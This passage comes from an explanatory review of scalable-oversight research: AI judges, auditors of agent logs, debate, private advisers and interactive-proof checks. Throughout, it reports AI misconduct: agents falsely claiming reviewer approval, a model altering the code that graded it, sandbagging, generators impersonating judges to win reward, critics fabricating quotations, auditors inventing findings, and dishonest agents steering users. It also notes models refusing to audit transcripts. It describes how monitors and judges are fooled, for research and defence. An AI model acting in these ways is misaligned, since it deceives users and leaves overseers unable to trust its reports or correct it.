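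There is less evidence on false acceptance because few cases were defective. For defects that should have reduced the amount awarded, the share students caught rose from 61% to 94% of 18 evaluations. For defects that should have prevented judgment entirely, it rose from 73% to 82% of 11 evaluations, a difference of one evaluation.

Nobody in the study wrote a filing to fool the tool, although the companies that file these cases have an obvious motive to do so, and defendants in Los Angeles respond to only 6% of debt collection suits. A verified quotation proves that the filing contains those words, but not that they are true. The results are good evidence that citations help people deal with honest errors and long documents, but they don't show how the tool would perform once debt buyers had learned what it looks for.

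### A false claim that somebody has already checked

Giving the AI tool access to the evidence itself might avoid the weakness of summaries. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges that could run code, query databases and inspect the files an agent had left behind. The judges had to decide whether the agent had completed its task, which the researchers knew from automatic checks.

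Each of four models judged the same runs with and without one added sentence, which falsely stated that an expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. Brown and colleagues took the majority of three attempts in each condition, and measured the harmful flip rate:

harmful flip rate = P(verdict wrong with the claim | verdict right without it)

The false claim overturned some of every model's correct verdicts on all five sets of tasks, and 40% of them in the worst combination of model and task set. In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly but still marked the run as a failure. Even an offhand remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work reversed about one in ten correct verdicts.

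Lack of investigation does not explain most of the harmful flips. For the two Claude models, 67% to 75% of them were like the database case, in which the judge gathered the evidence, reached the right conclusion in its own words, and then deferred to the expert. These models also changed their verdicts more often when they investigated for longer, although this may be because harder cases take longer. The two open-weight models more often invented evidence or stopped looking too soon.

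On four of the five sets of tasks, a false claim of failure misled the judges more than a false claim of success did. On the fifth, a set of fixes to real software, the judges were more easily persuaded to approve bad work than to reject good work. This set is the closest to the shop's situation.

Brown and colleagues describe the added sentence as a way to diagnose bias, but an adversary could also use it, and agents already produce something similar. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found agents that falsely claimed to have approval from a reviewing agent. The shop should take approvals from the system that records them and ignore any that the coding agent reports.

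Warning one AI judge that earlier reviews might be unreliable cut harmful flips from 18% to 5%, but it also reduced how often the added sentence corrected a wrong verdict, from 30% to 12%. The 5% is probably optimistic, because Brown and colleagues knew what kind of claim they were defending against when they wrote the warning. Requiring the judge to cite evidence for each criterion only reduced harmful flips from 18% to 16%. Citations are therefore much more useful for letting a person check the evidence than for making the AI judge more careful.

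The wording of honest notes also matters. Telling the judge in a note that a fault was present influenced it far more than asking it to check for the fault, so a colleague who hands work to an AI judge should pass on questions rather than conclusions. Where verdicts matter enough, the team could also run the judge with and without the note and have a person examine any disagreement. This would preserve the useful corrections but require a second run.

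### Ten bad records in ten thousand

Suppose a company has 10,000 records of its agents' work, and 10 of them contain serious misconduct. An AI screen catches 98% of the bad records and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Let q be the share of records that are bad, s the share of bad records the screen catches, and f the share of good records it flags. The chance that a flagged record is really bad is:

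P(bad | flagged) = s·q / (s·q + f·(1 − q))

The screen flags 9.8 bad records on average and 499.5 good ones. That makes about 510 flags, of which about 2% are real.

The screen is still useful because, at ten minutes a record, a reviewer could check the flagged records in 85 hours instead of spending almost 1,700 reading everything. But the reviewer would see about 50 false alarms for each real case, and Anthropic's testers became much worse at refusing a dangerous command after about that many prompts. If the reviewer dismisses half of the real cases out of habit, the process catches about five of the ten, however good the screen is.

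Lowering the false-alarm rate, f, helps far more than raising the catch rate, which is already close to its limit. f would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1% for half of the flags to be real. Passing the flags through another screen with the same error rates would leave about 35, of which 28% would be real. That result requires the two screens to make their mistakes independently, but AI reviewers often share errors.

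The result also depends heavily on how common the misconduct is. Zhang found severe cases of evading monitoring in about 2% of coding sessions, and of overstating success in about 2%. At that rate, the same screen would produce about 690 flags per 10,000 records, 29% of them real, which a reviewer could work with.

### AI auditors of agent logs

These error rates are close to what the best AI auditors achieve. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested how well five models could find misconduct in agent transcripts that METR had collected and partly labelled by hand. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on its task, and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. A news summary of the study, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers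 With False Alarms*, puts GPT-5's catch rate for reward hacking at 98% and gives a ratio of 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 real catches.

The agents in these transcripts may not have been trying to fool an auditor. In one example, OpenAI's o3 altered the code that graded its work and openly described the effect in its reasoning. An agent that had learned to leave out such remarks would be harder to catch. Most of the sandbagging was artificial, because researchers had typically told a model to do badly and then edited that instruction out of its reasoning. Two of Anthropic's newer models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to audit the transcripts, which limits their use as screening tools.

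Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are not yet practical where someone must catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is. Those estimates are less reliable when misconduct is rare. Among 10,000 records with 10 bad ones, the number of false alarms would vary by about 22 in either direction by chance, so the total number of flags cannot show whether there were 10 bad records or 30. An error in the assumed false-alarm rate would distort the estimate even more. If the true rate were 5.5% instead of 5%, the 50 extra flags would look like 50 more cases of misconduct. At 2% prevalence, with almost 200 real cases among the flags, these errors matter much less.

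Developers can train better auditors, but an auditor is then itself a model trained to win approval. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) first rewarded an auditor for how concerning its findings were, then for correctly identifying a behaviour they had planted in the model under investigation. Under these rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. It did better when a judge compared two investigations of the same model. Keeping false positives low also required training on models with nothing wrong with them, which made up half of the training in the best version. A small auditor trained this way matched a much larger one. The planted behaviours came from written instructions, but the auditor also did well on some models that had acquired their behaviours through training.

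These calculations all assume that a person who opens a flagged record can tell a real problem from a false alarm. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) tested this with human auditors who had an AI-written audit report. On the scale that Johnston and colleagues used for their detectors, where guessing scores 0.5, the auditors scored 0.51 after 30 minutes and 0.59 after 90, an improvement that could be due to chance. At one threshold of suspicion, they flagged 51% of the sabotaged records and 31% of the harmless ones. If 1% of real records were sabotaged and the auditors did equally well on them, only about 1.6% of the records they flagged would be sabotaged, compared with 1% if they picked records at random.

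## Giving the reviewer opposing arguments

A reviewer who reads an AI-written report sees one account of the evidence and can't easily tell what it leaves out or gets wrong. Several proposals therefore add a second AI system to challenge the first, either by arguing with it in front of the reviewer or by advising the reviewer privately.

### Consultancy and debate

In consultancy, one AI system, the consultant, argues for one answer, and the judge can usually question it before deciding. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in the judge's position. Researchers often have the consultant argue for the wrong answer in half the cases, so a judge who always agrees with it is right only half the time.

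In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before the same judge. A typical debate has four steps:

1. The judge sees a question and two possible answers, one of them correct.
2. Each debater writes a short argument for its assigned answer without seeing the other's.
3. Each reads the other's argument and writes a reply, usually for two or three rounds in all.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks an answer. If the debaters are in training, the winner earns the reward.

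Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a safety method in 2018. They assumed that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, because the liar has to keep a whole story consistent while the opponent needs to find only one flaw that the judge can confirm. At the online shop, a critic could tell the reviewer to test the double-charge fix by placing the same order twice. She would see the second payment fail without needing to understand the six edited files.

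Opposing arguments help only if the opponent can find the flaw and the judge can recognise it. An argument may also be too long for either side to isolate the faulty step, a difficulty that proofs about debate have to address. Opposing arguments also don't help if the judge is choosing the better speaker.

### Human judges with mistaken beliefs

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate in five experiments with 507 people. They chose ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft, and wrote ten narrower questions on each, all with a true and a false answer. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, who each had three turns of at most 100 words. It also played the consultant, which argued for the true answer in some sessions and the false one in others.

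A judge who already knows the answer will be right in any format, so Carro and colleagues measured participants' beliefs first. Participants chose between two opposing general statements, such as that people have or have not built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. The researchers called those who chose correctly "grounded" and the others "erroneous". They wanted about half of each, so when a sample was uneven they randomly removed responses from the larger group. Participants then answered a narrower question, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and answered again. Including both groups let the researchers count the wrong answers that a debate corrected as well as the correct answers that it changed to wrong ones.

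| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 92 | 80 |
| Correct before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Correct after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Average confidence (0–100) | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |

The improvement with debate was statistically significant. Consultancy changed more minds than debate (34 of 80, compared with 23 of 92), but slightly more often for the worse than for the better. It also raised confidence more than debate did, without improving accuracy, so it could mislead anyone who treats a confident reviewer as a reliable one.

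The pattern of changes is better evidence for debate than the final accuracy. The debate group's final accuracy of 57.6% is close to a coin toss, and with groups this small, chance could explain its lead over the consultancy group's 48.8%. The debate group also started below 50%, so random answers would probably have raised its score. But random answers would also have made about half of the 38 initially correct answers wrong, and only four judges switched from right to wrong. The consultancy group was also less balanced, with 48 grounded judges and 32 erroneous ones, compared with 47 and 45 for debate.

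Carro and colleagues then sorted judges who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and calculated how each group would have voted. Group accuracy under majority voting rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When confident judges' votes counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest figure for people in the study. The final difference between the two voting rules was only two groups. Most of the improvement probably came from the debates, since individual judges in an overlapping set of data were right 61.3% of the time. Other participants discussed the question in small groups after reading a debate, but this did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

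The results for AI judges were mixed. Among five commercial models that judged without an assigned belief, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be due to chance, and the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. One plausible explanation is that the commercial models could already answer most of the questions, so the debates added little. The small model may have been unable to evaluate the arguments.

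Adding more AI judges did not help much either. Carro and colleagues gave some judges a false belief and had groups of seven discuss the debate. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time but a wrong one only 8.6% of the time, so discussion among copies of the same model can spread a mistake. In groups that mixed different models and personas, minority judges gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time.

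### Adding rhetoric to one side

Carro and colleagues used the same model for both debaters and gave them the same rules, so neither side had a planned advantage in style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) deliberately created such an advantage. They used four detective puzzles with known solutions. One debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the puzzle had most often thought guilty. Judges read only the debate, which had two speeches setting out the facts, two accusations and two rebuttals. The debaters could interpret the facts differently but could not invent any.

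Liu and colleagues then rewrote one side's arguments using one of four techniques: anchoring the judge to an early framing of the case, adding length, using professional-sounding jargon, or relying on fallacies. They rewrote the true side in half of the manipulated debates and the false side in the other half, which separates the effect of the rhetoric from the effect of being right. There were 68 debates, including the four originals. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit.

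To measure the effect, let X be +1 if the manipulation helped the first speaker, −1 if it helped the second, and 0 if there was none. Liu and colleagues fitted the model

logit P(judge chooses the first speaker) = α + βX

where the logit of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)). They defined the shift toward the manipulated side as

Δ = ½ · [P(X = +1) − P(X = −1)]

The fitted chance of choosing the first speaker was 69.3% when the manipulation helped that speaker and 52.0% when it helped the other. Half the difference is the main result, a shift of 8.6 percentage points toward the manipulated side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone. The study therefore shows that this kind of rhetoric works overall, but not which technique is responsible.

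The 8.6-point figure is a poor estimate for ordinary rhetoric because of how Liu and colleagues selected the debates. They had six AI models judge each manipulated debate and kept it only if the manipulation moved at least one model toward the favoured side and none away from it. They rewrote the others until they passed. But an adversary could easily screen arguments the same way, so the figure may be reasonable for a deliberate attack.

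The raw results also show a less consistent pattern than the model does. With no manipulation, 70.8% of judges chose the first speaker. That fell to 66.9% when the manipulation helped the first speaker and 49.7% when it helped the second, so judges shifted toward the speaker being helped only when that was the second speaker. Only 72 people judged the original debates, which makes this pattern hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues also found that judges were right more often when the true side spoke first (63% versus 41%). But the speaking order was fixed within each of the four stories, so the true side may have spoken first in the easier ones.

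Judges were not good at noticing the manipulation. About 55% reported bias in the manipulated debates, compared with 49% in the original ones, and only 30% could identify the manipulated side. Those who did were less likely to vote for it (48%, compared with 63% of the others), but no more likely to name the culprit. Experience of debating or judging did not reliably protect them.

Confidence didn't help either, since the most confident judges were right less than half the time. This conflicts with Carro and colleagues' results, in which judges who reported a confidence of at least 85 were right 75% of the time. Weighting votes by confidence would help in the second case but could do harm in the first. A team that wants to use weighted voting should first check, on cases with known answers, whether its more confident reviewers are right more often.

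Liu and colleagues suggest checklists and scoring criteria that make judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies before reaching a verdict. Judges who cited physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for other judges, which seems to support the suggestion. But the difference came mainly from one story about a stolen necklace, and nobody has tested whether directing judges toward such evidence would make them more accurate.

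### Why both results can be true

Carro and colleagues measured whether a debate moves people from their prior beliefs toward the truth, and Liu and colleagues measured whether style sways people while they read one. Both effects can influence a verdict. If the effects were additive, manipulation by the false side would reduce Carro and colleagues' 57.6% to 49.0%, about the same as guessing. The two tasks are too different for this to be a prediction, but the measured effect of rhetoric is large enough to cancel the measured benefit of debate.

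In Liu and colleagues' study, manipulation did not lower overall accuracy, because it helped the true side as often as the false one. In practice, an adversary would use it for the false side, and an honest debater might not use it at all. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern average cases rather than the worst claims an adversary could choose, because their debaters defended fixed statements.

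The two studies also differed in how the side arguing for the truth could win. In the debate about supersonic aircraft, one side could tell the judge that Concorde had begun carrying passengers in 1976. A judge who did not know this learned something important if she believed it. In the detective puzzles, both sides had the same facts and argued about what those facts meant. The published figures imply that judges named the culprit in only about 51% of the original debates, so arguing for the truth gave no visible advantage even before Liu and colleagues added rhetoric. Earlier experiments, as Carro and colleagues summarise them, fit this explanation. Debate did better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, but results were mixed when everyone had the same information.

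Debate therefore seems most promising where it ends in something the judge can confirm herself, such as a failed payment. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends this idea by having the AI systems work together, rather than compete, to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that a much weaker judge can check. This removes the reward for persuading the judge, but the systems have to cooperate honestly in choosing those points.

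### Training a model against a critic

Liu and colleagues told their debaters which techniques to use. A developer who trains debaters to win may get such techniques without asking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied this at Google DeepMind, using competition-style maths problems and a weaker AI model as the judge. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts replace human ones.)

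In the ordinary version, a generator model wrote a solution, and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The generator's reward, r, was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, a critic wrote an objection for the judge to read before voting, and the critic's reward was 1 − r. One model learned to be both generator and critic, while the judge stayed the same. Both versions used the correct answers to measure progress but not for training.

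Without the critic, accuracy rose to 72.6% and then fell, while the reward went on rising. The generator had learned to hack the judge. By late in training, almost all of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic, and the judge's own analyses had shrunk from about 3,000 words to 500. With the critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training directly on correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap:

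(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The stability matters more than the extra two points because a developer who needs a judge usually has no correct answers to check against, and so cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

Debate did not work until Kenton and colleagues limited the length of the critic's objections. In early experiments, the objections became much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Penalties for exceeding a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think training with debate probably leads to judge hacking unless something restricts the players. They also cite a similar experiment by other researchers in which the generator became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. However, a critic limited to 150 words may be unable to explain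 a subtle error.

The reward encourages false objections. Suppose the solution is correct and the judge would accept it in all eight votes. A critic gets no reward for confirming the solution, but gets 0.25 if it invents an error that persuades the judge in two of the votes. Kenton and colleagues instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did. A human reviewer using such a critic would learn almost nothing from the fact that it objected, so she would have to check the objection itself.

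Letting the generator reply to the critic can help when the judge is weak. When Kenton and colleagues made their judge answer in under fifty words without any private reasoning, the critic began to bluff and fabricate quotations. Adding a rebuttal kept this judge more reliable and brought accuracy almost back to the level of the normal judge with one critique. The rebuttal made no difference with the normal judge. Showing the judge two solutions to compare led to faster hacking than the ordinary version, and using a critic that did not learn alongside the generator brought no improvement.

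This is the best evidence so far that debate can slow judge hacking, but the judge was an AI model, the problems had definite answers, and training took longer and cost more. A human judge may be worse than the model at checking the mathematics but better at noticing a fabricated quotation, so debate may work better or worse with people.

### When a single critique is enough

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, examined when a critic helps a weak AI judge. They measured only whether the judge's verdicts became more accurate, using 976 programming problems and 120 abstract logic puzzles. Despite the title, they did not train any models on those verdicts.

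A stronger model, the proposer, wrote an answer and defended it. In the debate version, a critic decided whether it agreed with the answer and then argued for its view. Neither model had to defend an assigned answer, so the comparison is fairer to consultancy than in Carro and colleagues' design, where the consultant sometimes had to argue for a false claim.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges on correct and incorrect answers separately and averaged the two, so a judge could not score well by accepting every answer. Compared with consultancy, debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five model pairings and had no detectable effect in the other two. In the three pairings that improved, false acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while false rejections hardly changed. Adding a second consultant instead of a critic did not produce the same benefit on the programming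 problems.

Two conditions separated the successful pairings from the others:

- The critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was alone.
- The judge checked the critic's claims instead of merely summarising them.

The second condition is easy to overlook. In one of the unsuccessful pairings, Elasky and colleagues examined correct verdicts and found that the judge had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of them when it had no critic, but in only 16% to 31% when it had one. The judge could report the critic's opinion instead, which seems to be why it checked less. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and because both conditions failed together, the study can't show whether meeting one would have been enough.

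Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the successful pairings, removing the later exchanges left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. Kenton and colleagues did find a benefit from a rebuttal, but it appeared during training and only with a weakened judge, so the two results do not conflict.

This suggests an inexpensive arrangement for the shop, in which one independent critic reads the code change and makes one short objection, preferably as a test that the reviewer can run. Before relying on this arrangement, the shop should try it on old changes with known faults to see whether the critic finds errors that the reviewers miss and whether the reviewers actually run the tests.

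### A private adviser

Most people use AI systems outside formal debates, for decisions such as choosing an investment or whether to let an agent open a folder, and the only system they hear from may be working against them. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested adding another model, called a warden, that reads the conversation and privately advises the user. After each message from the agent, the warden either sends a short warning or stays silent. It cannot block anything, and it does not see the agent's private reasoning.

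In their preregistered study, 120 people each went through four scenarios with an AI agent:

- choosing between two job candidates
- deciding how much of their computer a coding agent could access
- choosing a bold or a safe strategy to present to a board
- picking one of three investment funds

In two of the four, chosen at random, the agent had a hidden goal, such as steering the user to a fund with high broker fees. In the other two it was honest. Some participants had a warden throughout, and the others had none. The warden was an older, weaker model than the agent. This matters because people may have to protect themselves from systems stronger than any they control.

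The participants' decisions matched the agent's hidden goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. Both figures include people who would have made that choice anyway. The reduction was 45 percentage points for investments, 39 for file access and 38 for the board presentation. The 19-point reduction for hiring was not statistically significant.

Wardens also raised false alarms. When the agent was honest, participants with a warden made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often. In the hiring scenario, the warden tended to treat an honest discussion of a candidate's weaknesses as an attempt to steer the user. In the investment scenario, it treated an honest recommendation of the fund with the best expected return as suspicious. Some of the damage was mild, since people who refused an honest coding agent access to a folder usually offered to send it the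 specific files instead.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how many agents are dishonest. Let a be the share of conversations with a dishonest agent. The warden prevents 35.0·a bad decisions per hundred conversations and spoils 8.6·(1 − a) good ones. If both kinds of error cost the same, it does more good than harm only when

a > 8.6 / (8.6 + 35.0) ≈ 0.20

A permanent warden breaks even when one agent in five is dishonest. If being manipulated is ten times as bad as missing a good recommendation, it breaks even at about one in forty. A permanent warden therefore makes more sense for decisions about granting access to files than for choosing a fitness tracker.

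Wachowiak and colleagues also ran simulations in which AI models replaced the users. Wardens cut the dishonest agents' success from 34.7% to 12.3%, and even a warden no more capable than the simulated user reduced it to 13.5%. Full explanations worked much better than an alert that only flagged a risk. But the simulated users followed warnings much more closely than people did, so these results are more useful for comparing designs than for predicting how well wardens would protect people.

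### If the adviser is compromised

The wardens in this study were honest, though sometimes mistaken. Wachowiak and colleagues did not test an adviser that an adversary controls or misleads, but there are reasons to expect poor results.

Participants rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5, and its false alarms led some of them to reject good advice. A hostile warden could do this deliberately by warning users against an honest agent. It could also stay silent while a dishonest agent manipulated them, which may be worse than having no warden, because users who expect warnings can mistake silence for approval. An adversary might not need to control the warden, since the dishonest agent writes much of the text the warden reads and could try to influence the warden through it, as authors have done with AI paper reviewers.

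Users would probably be slow to notice. The first three experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) suggest that people can learn over several conversations how reliable an assistant is, but only if they find out the right answers. Someone who turns down an investment on a warden's advice may never learn whether the warning was justified.

*AI Watchdog* (2026), a study of a similar defensive tool, found that one version of the tool's warnings made people comply less with manipulation but did not make them report more awareness of it. The paper therefore treats independent auditing of the tool as a minimum requirement. It also recommends running the tool on the user's own device, because a tool that read many people's conversations could reveal who is easiest to manipulate, and that information would be valuable to a company with the wrong incentives.

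The adviser should at least come from a different supplier than the agent. The user should keep a record of the advice, including cases where the adviser gave none, so that someone can later compare it with what happened. Showing the warnings to the agent and letting it reply would expose some false ones and turn the arrangement into a debate, but it would also reveal to a dishonest agent what the adviser had noticed.

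## Small checks with a bounded error rate

Confirming a single detail rarely shows that a whole piece of work is right. Interactive proofs, which computer scientists introduced in 1985, use small checks to reach a verdict on a large claim. A weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover, and a theorem limits how often the prover can get a false claim accepted, whatever answers it gives.

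Suppose a man says he can taste the difference between two brands of cola. His sister can't, so she tests him. In each round, she tosses a coin where he can't see it to decide which brand to pour, then asks him which it is. If he can't tell them apart, he has a 1/2 chance of being right in each round and a 1/32 chance, or about 3%, of being right in all five. If he can, he passes every round. Five correct answers therefore give her good evidence of a difference she can't taste, and he never has to explain how he does it. The method depends on a fresh coin toss in each round and on his not seeing the result.

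### A verifier who makes mistakes

In the classical theory the verifier is an algorithm, which never misreads a label. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, which Baotong Zhang, Dean Foster and João Sedoc published in September 2026, puts a fallible person in its place. An AI system makes a claim, such as that a conference timetable has no conflicts, and a reviewer proceeds as follows:

1. She decides in advance how many rounds she has time for and how much evidence she needs.
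2. In each round she asks a question, and the system supplies the details.
3. She checks them. If the check fails, she rejects the claim immediately.
4. If the check passes, her evidence value rises. She accepts the claim once the value reaches her threshold.
5. If she runs out of rounds first, she rejects the claim.

She can also ask for explanations, but the answers do not count as evidence.

Two bounds describe each check. The first, q, is the highest chance that a false claim passes when she carries out the check correctly. The second, c, is the lowest chance that she carries it out correctly. Together they give the highest chance that a false claim passes the check as she actually performs it:

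q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

A false claim is certain to fail only if the check would expose it and she makes no mistake, which happens with probability at least c(1 − q). This is the worst case, in which a false claim passes every check she gets wrong.

The evidence value M starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄, where q̄ is an upper bound on the probability that a false claim passes that check. The reviewer accepts the claim when M reaches 1/δ, where δ is the false acceptance rate she will tolerate. For a rate of 5%, the threshold is 20. A check that false claims rarely pass therefore raises M much more than one they nearly always pass.

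The first theorem guarantees soundness, with δ as the error rate:

P(accept | claim is false) ≤ δ

This is because M behaves like a gambler's money in a game that doesn't favor him. If the claim is false, the next check multiplies M by 1/q̄ with probability at most q̄ and otherwise reduces it to zero, so M does not grow on average. A gambler who starts with $1 and plays only such games has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. If his chance were higher, he could stop at $20 and leave with more than $1 on average, which such games don't allow.

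This reasoning covers the whole review, not just its last round, so the reviewer can stop as soon as she reaches the threshold. The rounds do not have to be independent. The system and the reviewer can adapt their answers and questions to each other, as long as q remains a valid bound given everything that has happened so far.

Unrestricted follow-up questions would normally break that condition, because a prover could steer her away from the flaw. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc solve this by having her choose at random between two kinds of question. With a probability λ that she sets before the round, she uses a reference check that catches any false claim with probability at least ρ. Otherwise, she asks whatever she likes. The bound is then q = 1 − λρ, even if her own questions catch nothing, provided the prover can't tell which kind of question it is answering.

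The second theorem is about completeness. Let a be the lowest chance that an honest system gives her what she needs for the check. If K passed checks are enough to reach the threshold and fit into her time, then:

P(accept | claim is true) ≥ a₁c₁ × a₂c₂ × … × a_K c_K

Each extra check makes false acceptance less likely but gives a true claim another chance to fail. The soundness target therefore sets a minimum length for the review, and the completeness target sets a maximum. In one of the paper's examples, any length from 2 to 11 rounds meets both targets, but in others no length does.

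### Checking a timetable

Suppose the organiser of a small conference lists ten requirements for the timetable, such as that a particular speaker's two sessions do not overlap. A faulty timetable breaks at least one of them. In each round, she picks one requirement at random and checks the relevant entries against the original records. If she makes no mistakes in checking, a faulty timetable passes each round with probability at most 0.9. The chance that it passes every round is at most 5.2% after 28 rounds and 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%, after 29.

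People are not faultless. If she wrongly fails 1% of good checks, a correct timetable survives all 29 only 75% of the time. At 0.1% it survives 97% of the time. Her mistakes also weaken soundness, because she may draw the broken requirement and fail to notice. The paper's formulas, with a system that always supplies the right records, give these results:

| Chance of a correct check, c | Bound on false acceptance after 29 passes | Passes needed for 5% | Chance that a true claim survives them |
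|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.7% | 29 | 100% |
| 99.9% | 4.7% | 29 | 97% |
| 99% | 4.9% | 29 | 75% |
| 95% | 5.5% | 31 | 20% |
| 90% | 6.5% | 32 | 3% |

Her mistakes reduce completeness much more than soundness. A mistake can hide the broken requirement only in the rounds when she draws it, about one in ten, but a mistake in any round can make her reject a correct timetable. She could prevent most of these false rejections by repeating any failed check and rejecting the timetable only if it fails again. If she errs 1% of the time and her mistakes are independent, she then accepts a correct timetable with a probability of 99.7%, and she needs only one more check, 30 in all, to keep false acceptance below 5%.

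The organiser in this example would do better to check each of the ten requirements once, which takes 10 checks instead of 29. With a 1% error rate, a correct timetable would pass about 90% of the time and a faulty one at most 1% of the time, and both figures are better than with random draws. Random draws from a list of J requirements need about 3J passes for a 5% bound when one broken requirement makes the claim false. The same problem arises in Zhang, Foster and Sedoc's example of a ten-session timetable with 100 requirements. If the organiser does 90% of checks correctly, she needs 332 passes, or 1,663 if she uses only a fifth of her questions for random draws. They acknowledge that checking the whole list once would show whether the timetable is correct if nobody made mistakes.

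Random checks save work only if a false claim fails many of them. If every faulty timetable broke at least 30 of the 100 requirements, nine passes would be enough with faultless checking. Some tasks allow a type of check in which even a single error makes many of the possible checks fail. To verify that C is the product of two matrices A and B, a reviewer can pick a random list t of zeros and ones and compare A(Bt) with Ct. If even one entry of C is wrong, at least half of all possible lists produce a mismatch. Five faultless passes therefore reduce the chance of accepting a wrong C to 3%, however large the matrices are. For 20-by-20 matrices, checking random entries of C instead would take about 1,200 passes.

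Zhang, Foster and Sedoc use this test to show that several small checks can work better than one large one. They assume that a person does each small check correctly about 99% of the time but multiplies the full matrices correctly only 94% of the time. Five small checks then have a false acceptance bound of 3.3%, compared with 6.2% for the full multiplication, and both methods accept a true claim more than 90% of the time. However, they invented these reliability figures, and the full multiplication also meets both targets when they halve its assumed difficulty.

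### Where the error rates come from

The guarantee applies only to claims that are definitely true or false, so it doesn't cover matters of taste or contested judgments. It also doesn't cover claims about how a program behaves on every possible input. The online shop's reviewer could use the method to check that the new code handles ten listed payment cases correctly, but not to check that it never blocks a legitimate purchase.

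She also needs records that the AI system cannot alter, since a timetable checked against falsified records will pass every time. The claim must also stay the same, because each revised answer starts a new review with a new 5% risk. The theorems do not bound the total risk from a system that keeps revising and resubmitting.

The hardest requirement to meet is c, the bound on the organiser's reliability. In the timetable example, q comes from the random draw, but nothing in the task determines c. It has to hold in every round and against every answer, including accurate answers that the system lays out confusingly, so an average success rate from a study does not provide it. If the organiser became as careless as Anthropic's testers were after fifty prompts, and noticed a broken requirement in only 5% of the rounds where she drew it, the bound on false acceptance after 29 passes would be 86%.

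Nobody has yet measured these bounds with people. The paper's simulations used only language models, and the model acting as verifier followed neither the prescribed checks nor the threshold rule. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 screened reasonably well, accepting 7 of 47 wrong initial answers from a stronger model and 101 of 151 right ones. On a harder set, the same pair of models did no better than chance, and the verifier accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones, possibly because it could not properly check claims beyond its own knowledge.

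The closest evidence from human judges is older and not encouraging. William Saunders and colleagues at the research organisation Ought (2020) tested factored evaluation, in which different people each judge one step of an argument without seeing the rest. An expert read a film review, made a clearly true or clearly false claim about it, and supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations that might undermine each step. At least four participants then estimated how likely each step was to hold, and the argument failed if any step looked weak.

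The team collected 2,722 judgments on 49 arguments. With the most favourable rule for combining them, the process accepted 10 of 24 true claims and only one of 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69%. But participants disagreed widely about the same steps, so the result depended heavily on the rule. Two other rules gave accuracies of 59% and 55%, and the team had chosen the rules after seeing the data. Participants also tended to believe the steps, and their average estimate for most of them was above 50% even where the expert had written the claim to be false.

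Many of the steps turned out not to be small. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats". The critic meant immature people in their twenties, but this was clear only from remarks scattered through the review. In most of the false acceptances, participants failed to notice that key evidence was missing. No quotation can show that something is absent, so the second expert couldn't point this out either. When an argument is split up, some errors are visible only to a reader who sees several pieces together.

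### Human judgment as a black box

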